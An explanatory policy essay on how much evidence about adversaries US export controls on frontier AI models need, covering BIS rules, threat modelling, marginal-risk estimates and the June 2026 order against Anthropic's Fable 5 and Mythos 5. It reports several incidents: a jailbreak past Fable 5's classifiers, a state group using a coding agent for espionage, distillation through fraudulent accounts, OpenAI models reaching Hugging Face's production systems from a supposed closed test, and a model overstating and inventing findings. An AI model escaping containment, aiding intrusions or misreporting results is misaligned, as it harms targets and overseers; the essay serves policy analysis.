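# How much evidence about adversaries export controls on frontier AI models need

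## What is controlled and what the two sides claim

Export controls require a government licence before an item, software or knowledge goes to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Since January 2025, BIS has tried several times to bring AI under these regulations. It put the most advanced AI models on its list of controlled items, then announced that it would not enforce the entry. In June 2026, it ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models. In November 2026, it restricted renting advanced computing power to companies based in China.

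Each of these steps raises a question about evidence. Suppose tests show that a new model is unusually good at finding the kind of software flaws that hackers use to break into networks. No intelligence report describes a foreign service that plans to use the model, and software companies want it to find and repair the same flaws. May an official restrict the model on this evidence?

US law probably allows export controls on frontier AI models without evidence about a particular adversary. Congress set out the purposes of export control in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. One is to restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", to the detriment of US security. Another is to focus controls on technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat". Neither requires officials to name an enemy, and the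 second doesn't require them to predict that anyone will use the technology. But Congress also told officials to weigh the economic impact before they act and to control no more than necessary. It added that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective on goods widely available abroad, and that officials should limit such controls to protecting "specific" US interests, where "specific" describes the interest and not the threat. The statute therefore leaves open the harder question of what a restriction should be based on.

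### What counts as an export

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States by any means is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can be a release, and so can letting someone inspect an item that reveals the technology. For example, letting an Indian engineer read controlled source code in a California laboratory counts as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, because they count as "U.S. persons".

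The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled program that a machine runs and a person cannot readily read. Roughly, the rule covers learning how something works but not merely running it, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI.

### Weights and hosted access

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the trained numbers that turn a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, points out in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that they can also strip out the model's restrictions, adapt it for attacks or study it to build a rival. Most customers of the leading American companies instead have hosted access, which means the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send questions and get answers over the internet.

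Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, because anyone may have copied the file and each copy works as well as the original. An order to delete the weights would remove only the copies held by people who chose to obey it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this is why models with published weights have so far escaped export restrictions, and he finds it a little ironic.

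With hosted access, every use is a new request to the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse a customer, a country, a type of question, or everyone. Anthropic refused everyone in June 2026 because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The official with the flaw-finding model can therefore leave it on sale, watch who uses it and for what, and cut off access if evidence of misuse turns up. Publishing the weights would remove this option. Cutting off access later gives only partial protection, because a hostile user keeps any flaw the model has already found for them. A user may also collect enough answers to train an imitation (engineers call this distillation), and a thief who copies the weights ends the provider's control altogether.

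Whether hosted access is an export is disputed. Reddie observes that the weights never leave the country and that only the use of a capability crosses the border. BIS used to advise that companies renting out cloud computing capacity ship nothing to the user and so need no licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice. The law firm also doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, since BIS had asked Congress for a new statute on remote access and Congress has not passed one.

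The Law Reform Institute offers a different legal basis for applying export controls to hosted models. It argues that a model's answers can themselves be controlled information, because the legal definitions depend on content and not on who or what produced it. The institute put plain questions, without trying to trick the models, to systems from four leading American developers. Each model produced, for at least one category of weapon, information that would probably need a licence under the State Department's separate rules on arms. The test was a proof of concept, and nobody built the items to check the answers. If the legal argument is sound, an official could treat particular answers as exports without treating all use of the model as an export.

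### Two ways to write a control

A list-based control applies because of what an item is. Officials write an entry, usually with a technical parameter, and an exporter whose product matches it needs a licence for the destinations concerned, whoever the buyer is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an entry for "neural computers". In January 2025 BIS added an entry for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. BIS deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

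Under this form of control, capability is reason enough to restrict an export. Officials judge adversaries once, in general terms, when they choose the parameter and the destinations. After that, nobody has to prove anything about a particular buyer.

An end-use control applies because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, regardless of the item's performance. The standard example is the "catch-all" rules that the United States adopted in the early 1990s. They forbid anyone to export any American item without a licence, however ordinary the item, if the exporter knows that it will be used in work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. CSET explains that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and that an exporter who avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. A later rule, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses'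 or 'military end users'*, names specific countries. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item under the regulations that the exporter knows is meant for military use. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers a set list of items.

End-use rules take the opposite approach. They restrict an item only if a particular fact about the user is known. The seller has to notice that fact, so even an official with no intelligence about users can leave the rule in force and rely on exporters to act on warning signs.

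In practice the two forms overlap. Under § 744.21, BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of military use, which is a lower standard than knowledge. Such a notice to a single company is called an is-informed letter. In October 2022 BIS used a similar power, over activities that "could involve" a dangerous end use, to stop Americans from supporting the production of advanced chips in China. That is formally a control on conduct and purpose, but it covers a whole tier of an industry without a finding about what any one factory's chips will be used for.

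The November 2026 rule combines the two outright. Its new end-use provision, § 744.24, requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that serves companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, added up over all the chips concerned. The rule does not require proof that the customer works for an army. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

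*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a data centre's inability to identify its customers as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Under WilmerHale's stricter reading of the rule, the exporter is then presumed to know of a violation, so a gap in the evidence is enough to stop the sale.

The older catch-all rules would do little to control the flaw-finding model, because breaking into networks is not on their list of weapons. The official could instead write a list entry for models that pass some test of flaw-finding, or notify the developer of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military or intelligence body will use the model. As worded, the rule on such notices requires a judgement about risk but not a report of anyone's plans.

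### Four meanings of "specific"

People who call for a specific threat before a control may have any of four things in mind.

- **A named adversary.** This may be as broad as a country or as narrow as one unit of one intelligence service. The official has none.
- **A demonstrated capability.** Someone has tested the model and it does the dangerous thing. The official has this.
- **A traced route to harm.** Somebody has followed the steps from access to damage. Here the attacker must get access, find a flaw that matters, turn it into a working attack and reach a target before the owner repairs it. The official can sketch these steps but has not checked them, and defenders with the same model may break the chain at the last one.
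- **A numerical estimate.** This is a probability, ideally with a size of harm beside it. The official has none, and could supply one only by guessing.

A government may know a great deal about a hostile service without knowing whether a given model would help it. Putting a number on a claim makes it more precise but doesn't necessarily add evidence, because the number may be based on years of records or on nothing. The table lists what someone must establish before each of the controls above applies to a particular export.

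| Control | Named adversary | Demonstrated capability | Traced route to harm | Numerical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List entry for model weights (2025, since deleted) | No, though destination matters | No; the amount of computation used in training stands in for it | No | No |
| Weapons catch-all rules | No particular country | No | Partly: the item will serve weapons work | No; "high probability" in words |
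| Military end-use rule, § 744.21 | Seven countries | No | Partly: the item will serve a military use or user | No; "unacceptable risk" in words, for notices |
| Data-centre rule, § 744.24 | A class of companies, by headquarters | No; a quantity of computing power | Partly: remote access through a data centre | No; "unacceptable risk" in words, for notices |

None of the four rules requires a stated probability or a test of what the item can do in an adversary's hands. The flaw-finding model fits these rules awkwardly because the official's only solid evidence is a test result.

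Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between testing only whether a model has a sensitive capability and testing whether it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other tools already allow. If three foreign models find the same flaws, the official's test is accurate, but the control would still achieve very little.

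### The two positions

Those who want evidence first argue that a control based on possibility alone tends to spread to nearly every leading model, because nearly all of them can do something an official could call sensitive. The costs to domestic companies and their customers in allied countries are certain, while the benefit depends on an adversary who may not exist or may already have an equivalent. Such a control is also hard to end, because if officials never said what they expected to happen, no later event can prove them wrong. James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, takes this side in an essay for the center, arguing that effective controls rest on experience and actual evidence.

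The opposing side argues that governments learn about secret programmes late or not at all. Hostile intelligence services hide their plans, so finding no evidence of a programme is only a weak reason to think none exists. A rule that restricts release only when officials can name a programme would therefore permit release whenever the adversary has hidden its programme well. If the release cannot be undone, proof that arrives afterwards is no use. Hoefer states this argument clearly and thinks it is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, but he does not adopt it. He asks for a published standard that links test findings to restrictions.

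Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of specific evidence is missing. Lewis objects to the lack of demonstrated risk and also doubts that American models can do anything unique, so a report naming a hostile service would answer only part of his objection. Someone who favours early controls can accept a demand for tests, which a laboratory can run before release, but reject a demand for a named adversary, which only an intelligence agency can meet, and perhaps not in time. Marginal risk is harder to test than capability, because testing it requires current knowledge of what every rival model can do. Hoefer doubts that the agencies concerned have that knowledge, and he expects them to favour the broader kind of control as a result, whether or not it is better.

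## How a threat model for a frontier model is built

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what route, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Analysts build one in six steps: they choose the asset to protect, describe the attackers and their resources, trace the routes to the asset, estimate how often an attacker would get past the obstacles, estimate the size of the harm, and subtract whatever harm the attacker could do without the model. The official with the flaw-finding model has a test result, which helps with estimating how often an attacker would get past the obstacles but provides little of what the other steps need.

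### The asset and the attackers

Much of the work on protecting frontier models starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND chose the weights as the asset to protect because a single file holds the result of all the spending on training. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file needs only the model's architecture, which the file may reveal, and computers to run it on.

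RAND sorted attackers by their resources, not by nationality or motive. Its five classes of "operational capacity" apply to individual operations, so one state may run operations in several classes at once.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
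| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

These classes let a planner ask what a state service could do without specifying which state or whether it has any such plan. They are least reliable for the most capable attackers, who matter most for export controls. When RAND asked experts to score how feasible 38 methods of stealing weights were for each class, the experts agreed far more about the three lower classes than about the two state-level ones. Many of the national security experts also told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never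 become public, so a count of detected operations would understate the danger. This supports the case for acting early, but it doesn't show how large the undercount is.

RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework, keeping the five classes but changing the asset to the techniques and know-how that make models better. Such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee can give one away in a conversation, and the experts consulted for the report worried most about human sources, including careless staff. The choice of asset therefore affects the choice of control. A licence requirement for weights doesn't cover a technique that a departing employee remembers, but the deemed-export rule might.

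### Three routes, and what real adversaries have done

An attacker can steal the weights, misuse hosted access, or copy the model by training another one on its answers. There is little public evidence of theft. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Misuse and copying are better documented, though mostly by the companies that sell the models.

The best-known case of misuse involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that used the company's coding agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer) for espionage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure. The group disguised its work as defensive testing and targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people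 stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Outside analysts said the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The operators had to check the model's findings by hand because it overstated some results and made others up.

This is about as good as public evidence of intent gets. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had gone beyond planning. The evidence on capability is weaker. There were few successes, and nobody has published an estimate of what the same people would have achieved with a freely available model, so the case gives no figure for marginal risk. The thirty targets show how widely one team can spread its effort, but not how many such teams exist. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that developers' announcements about dangerous models are part of a publicity race for investment,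 which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

A criminal case shows more about how much a model can help a weak attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybercriminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Without help, they would probably have managed much less. But this was ordinary crime, and a control aimed at foreign states would not necessarily have affected it.

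Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy from the company's Claude models. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed such copying in February 2026, and that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

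The scale here is clear. The three companies had a commercial aim, to improve their own models, and nothing in the disclosures shows that they planned to attack anybody. The figures also show that a determined company could get past Anthropic's regional restrictions on a large scale. They do not show how much capability the companies gained, because 16 million answers could teach another model a lot or a little, depending on the questions. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a provider that looked only for unusually heavy users might have missed many of them.

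GTG-1002 is a reason to monitor what all users do, while the copying is a reason to check who they are. The copying also casts doubt on any control that relies on providers to sort users by country.

### Obstacles and harm

Most attacks need several steps to succeed in turn, so analysts multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attack has four steps and each works half the time once the earlier ones have worked. The whole attack then succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a model raises every step to 60%, the total rises to about 13%. Making one step certain and leaving the others at 50% raises it to 12.5%. The significance of a capability test on one step therefore depends on how hard the other steps are.

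Researchers test longer chains on "cyber ranges", or simulated networks. One range used by the UK's AI Security Institute has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model completed it before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. By July, an openly published model had completed it in one of ten.

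Ten attempts is a small sample, and two successes give an exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 3% to 56%. The targets were also easier than many real ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the ranges had no active defences, and that models could not yet carry out a whole attack alone against a well-defended target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. It also put the cost of a full attempt on a simulated company at about £65, so an attacker can afford to fail often.

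However, not all real companies are well defended. In July 2026, several OpenAI models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was a closed test environment. An export official can learn about capability and containment from this incident, but nothing about a foreign adversary's intentions, because no hostile user was involved.

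The next input is harm, and the result depends heavily on which estimate is used. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about one thirtieth of that central estimate. The $500 billion estimate leaves out the theft of intellectual property because it is hard to price. Stolen secrets are a large part of what a government fears from foreign espionage, so the estimate omits the harm most relevant to an export control.

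### Marginal risk in an invented example

The last step is to subtract what attackers could do without the model, which leaves the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard framework for marginal risk in 2024, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the idea as central to many analyses, although developers still rely mainly on capability tests. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

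Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year against a group of companies, and each success costs $200 million. They succeed 10% of the time with freely available models and would succeed 15% of the time with the model the government may restrict.

- Loss with freely available models: 10 × 10% × $200 million = $200 million a year.
- Loss with the restricted model: 10 × 15% × $200 million = $300 million a year.
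- Marginal loss: $100 million a year.

The $300 million is the gross loss, two thirds of which would happen even with a perfect control. A perfect control could therefore save at most $100 million. If half the attackers got the model despite the control, it would save about $50 million.

None of the inputs is certain, so it makes sense to vary them one at a time.

| Input varied | Range | Marginal loss a year |
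|---|---|---|
| Gain in success rate | 0 to 10 percentage points | $0 to $200 million |
| Number of attempts | 5 to 15 | $50 million to $150 million |
| Cost of each success | $100 million to $300 million | $50 million to $150 million |

Evidence about the gain would narrow the answer most. The gain is also the only input in the table that could reduce the marginal loss to zero and remove the reason for the control. The official can measure it by running the restricted model and the best free one against the same targets and comparing the results. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 15% one with reasonable confidence would take roughly 700 attempts with each model, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. The official would learn almost nothing about a gain of this size from ten attempts with each, although they might reveal a very large one.

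A report naming a hostile service would show that somebody means to attack, and might suggest how often, but it wouldn't show that the restricted model makes those attacks more successful. In this example, a laboratory could therefore do more than an intelligence agency to settle whether the control is worth having.

The example assumes that attackers try equally often with either model. If the better model led to two more attempts a year, the marginal loss would be $160 million instead of $100 million. Intelligence about attackers' plans would then matter more, because laboratory tests cannot measure how many people will want to try.

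### How developers choose their thresholds

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they track and the test results that trigger extra safeguards. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause the harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

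Under these criteria, a threat model needs a traced route to harm and a measurable capability, but not a named adversary or a probability. The test of newness is also weaker than it looks, because it uses 2021 as the baseline and ignores what rival models can do today. A danger could pass the test even if a dozen free models already posed it.

Other developers have published different thresholds for cyberattack, which Jackson and colleagues compare. Meta starts from an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the capabilities that would make it possible. Amazon asks whether a model gives a moderately skilled person material help beyond other publicly available research or tools, which comes close to a test of marginal risk. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no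 cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out, though the company still runs the tests. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold, which depends on its capabilities, without crossing Google DeepMind's, which depends on the expected harm.

Jackson and colleagues complain that most of these thresholds aren't grounded in specific threat models, and that governments' own thresholds are vague. The complaint seems fair. A developer can work with a rough threshold because the result is usually more testing or tighter safeguards in its own products. A government that used the same threshold for an export control would be cutting off other people's access, so it would need to know which attackers and harms the threshold was meant to cover.

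### What the quantitative models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the whole chain. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a top state intelligence service. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first without useful AI and then with it. They asked experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They then repeatedly sampled values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

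In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses, though no single factor explained the increase in all seven. The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and top-class state espionage, where small falls in several inputs multiplied into a large decrease. The espionage result matters for export controls, but it does not show that AI hinders spies, because human experts supplied estimates only for ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. An AI model playing five invented experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues attribute the decrease partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were too narrow, and partly to their view that the AI tools of the time would make work harder for skilled operators.

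In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the nine humans expected a much larger increase in total losses, in places more than ten times as large. The estimates ranged even more widely for more capable models. All four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty, unlike in the invented example, so better evidence on any one of them would not have settled the answer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, and they do not model how defenders would respond, so their results can't be used to estimate how much restricting access would reduce losses.

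Anterola and colleagues do include access. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the baseline, and scale the result by how freely people can obtain the model. They estimate that keeping the added harm from a model of Mythos Preview's class below $1 billion a year would require cutting its exposure to about 1.5% of the level under open public access. That implies added harm of roughly $67 billion a year under public access. Varying their estimate of global cybercrime across its interval moves this figure from about $13 billion to $133 billion.

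These figures are a weaker argument for restriction than they look, even though the lowest is far above the $1 billion threshold. The range reflects doubt about only one input. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, the attack volumes and the effect of access as illustrations, and say that someone should replace them with measurements. The threshold comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total losses. Their work is more useful for showing what an auditor would have to measure, such as how often false customers get through identity checks, than for its totals.

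### How to check the estimates

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this means collecting many forecasts, grouping those with similar probabilities and counting how many of the events happened. Of 100 independent events given a 20% chance, about 20 should happen, although anything from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. With only five such forecasts the check is nearly useless, because even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five events happens.

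Risk modellers try to improve estimates before any outcomes are known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. In the cyber study, each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them, then revised the answers after a discussion. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they arguably should. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. This check tests only consistency, and Murray and colleagues concede that all the experts might be far from the truth.

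It should be possible to check a threat model against records of common attacks, but those records are poor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to establish how many large financial firms suffer AI-enabled attacks each year and how many of those attacks lead to a data breach. No public source had complete figures for either. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and attackers rarely describe their failures.

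The probability of a rare catastrophe is even harder to estimate, because even a perfect record would contain almost no cases. An event with a 1% chance each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in 20 years. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that figure rises to 98%. Twenty years without the event would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, although they differ by a factor of ten. Four years without it would rule out only annual chances above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that for some dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, no relevant historical data exist.

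The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk, and so is a precise-looking estimate of its probability. Forecasters can make testable predictions about the steps that happen often, such as how many stages of a cyber range the next model will complete, how many fraudulent accounts a provider will find in a year, or what share of attempted intrusions will succeed. Forecasters who are badly wrong about these steps deserve less trust about the catastrophe, though a good record would not prove their larger estimate right.

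Better information about attackers would help too. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. The leaders ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that governments share classified threat intelligence with the laboratories, which would let developers compare their assumptions about state attackers with what the agencies have seen.

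## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted a flaw-finding model that Anthropic had just put on sale. Researchers at another company had reported a weakness in the model's safeguards about a day earlier. The department has published very little about its reasons, and many of the known facts come from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

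### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

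On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5, according to press reports collected in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, it switched both models off for everyone.

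Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement.

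Is-informed letters are usually much narrower than this one. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent them to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, requiring licences for dealings with particular customers in China. The letters are private and quick to issue, and a public rule often follows. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that this letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. The lack of required approval is harder to accept for a letter that covers every foreign national in the world than for one that covers a single buyer.

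### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq. They call for different evidence.

One is 50 U.S.C. 4817, under which the President runs an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must draw on public and classified information and consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then controls the identified technologies and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person" that an export needs a licence.

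Section 4817 does not require officials to name an adversary, but the questions about foreign development and effectiveness come close to a test of marginal risk. The interim power also appears to cover only technology that the interagency process has already identified. This makes Kessler's testimony awkward for the government, because Commerce skipped that step unless some earlier process had identified models of this kind. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before, so there is no past practice to go by.

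The other ground is 15 C.F.R. 744.22. BIS wrote this rule to carry out an instruction from Congress to control exports and assistance connected with foreign military intelligence services (BIS, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, 2021). Under paragraph (b), BIS may tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in a listed country, or of diversion to such use. The list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. BIS needs only a judgement about risk, as with notices under § 744.21, and it can act without public notice.

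Section 744.22 therefore fits the speed of the order better than section 4817, but it fits the scope worse. It requires a risk involving listed countries, and the order also cut off users in Britain, France and Canada. Officials could reply that a hostile intelligence service would sign up through a third country. Chinese developers had already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the rule mentions diversion. This is a reasonable argument for a broad licence requirement, although it would justify one for almost any online service. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

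Both grounds also depend on the disputed idea that using a hosted model is an export. Another difficulty, according to Mayer Brown, is that the statute defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

### What a court could review

A court could probably have decided whether Commerce had the power to issue the order, but not whether the risk was unacceptable. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted decisions under the *Export Control Reform Act* from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets judges review whether an agency had enough evidence. Courts have generally still heard claims that an agency exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. A judge could therefore have considered whether section 4817 required the interagency process before the order, or whether remote access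 is an export. The exemption would not remove the notice period in section 4817, which Congress wrote into that section separately.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued that the order went beyond the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. If it had continued, the court might have dismissed the case as moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal on that ground in an earlier case about arms-export licences, after the State Department gave up its policy of refusing the licences. An agency may therefore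 never have to defend a control in court if it withdraws the control within weeks.

### Three reported reasons, and who vouches for each

Press reports and official statements offer three reasons for the order, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

The best supported reason is that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has reviewed the researchers' report and confirms that it led to the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, confirmed that a trusted partner of both sides had raised the alarm, but did not name it. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House. The dispute here is over how serious the bypass was.

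The letter itself gives a different reason, the risk that the models would be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Reuters saw a copy, and its account appears in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In iTnews' version of the story, which has the same title, Reuters reports that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk", the regulation's phrase. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he made the finding that the rule requires but left out the facts behind it. The letter is good evidence that he made the finding, but it does little to show that the finding was right.

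The most alarming reason for the order has the weakest support. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. He relied on one unnamed source and could not establish how the White House had learned of this, which group it was or how the group got in. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

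The story changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan wrote that the group had reportedly used the bypass that Amazon found, a claim that is not in Albergotti's article. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described a concern that such a group might gain access in future, and advised readers to treat the motive as reported but not confirmed. Albergotti dates the launch of Mythos to April, when Anthropic released an earlier version to selected companies, so it is unclear whether the suspicion concerned that version or Mythos 5, which was three days old at the time of the order.

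### Two accounts of the dispute

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. After reviewing what it believed was the underlying report, Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. It argued that withdrawing models on such findings would stop nearly every new release from every leading developer. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

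The next day, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused because he did not think the risk was serious, and the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Nolan cites a Politico report in which senior officials called the order a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them.

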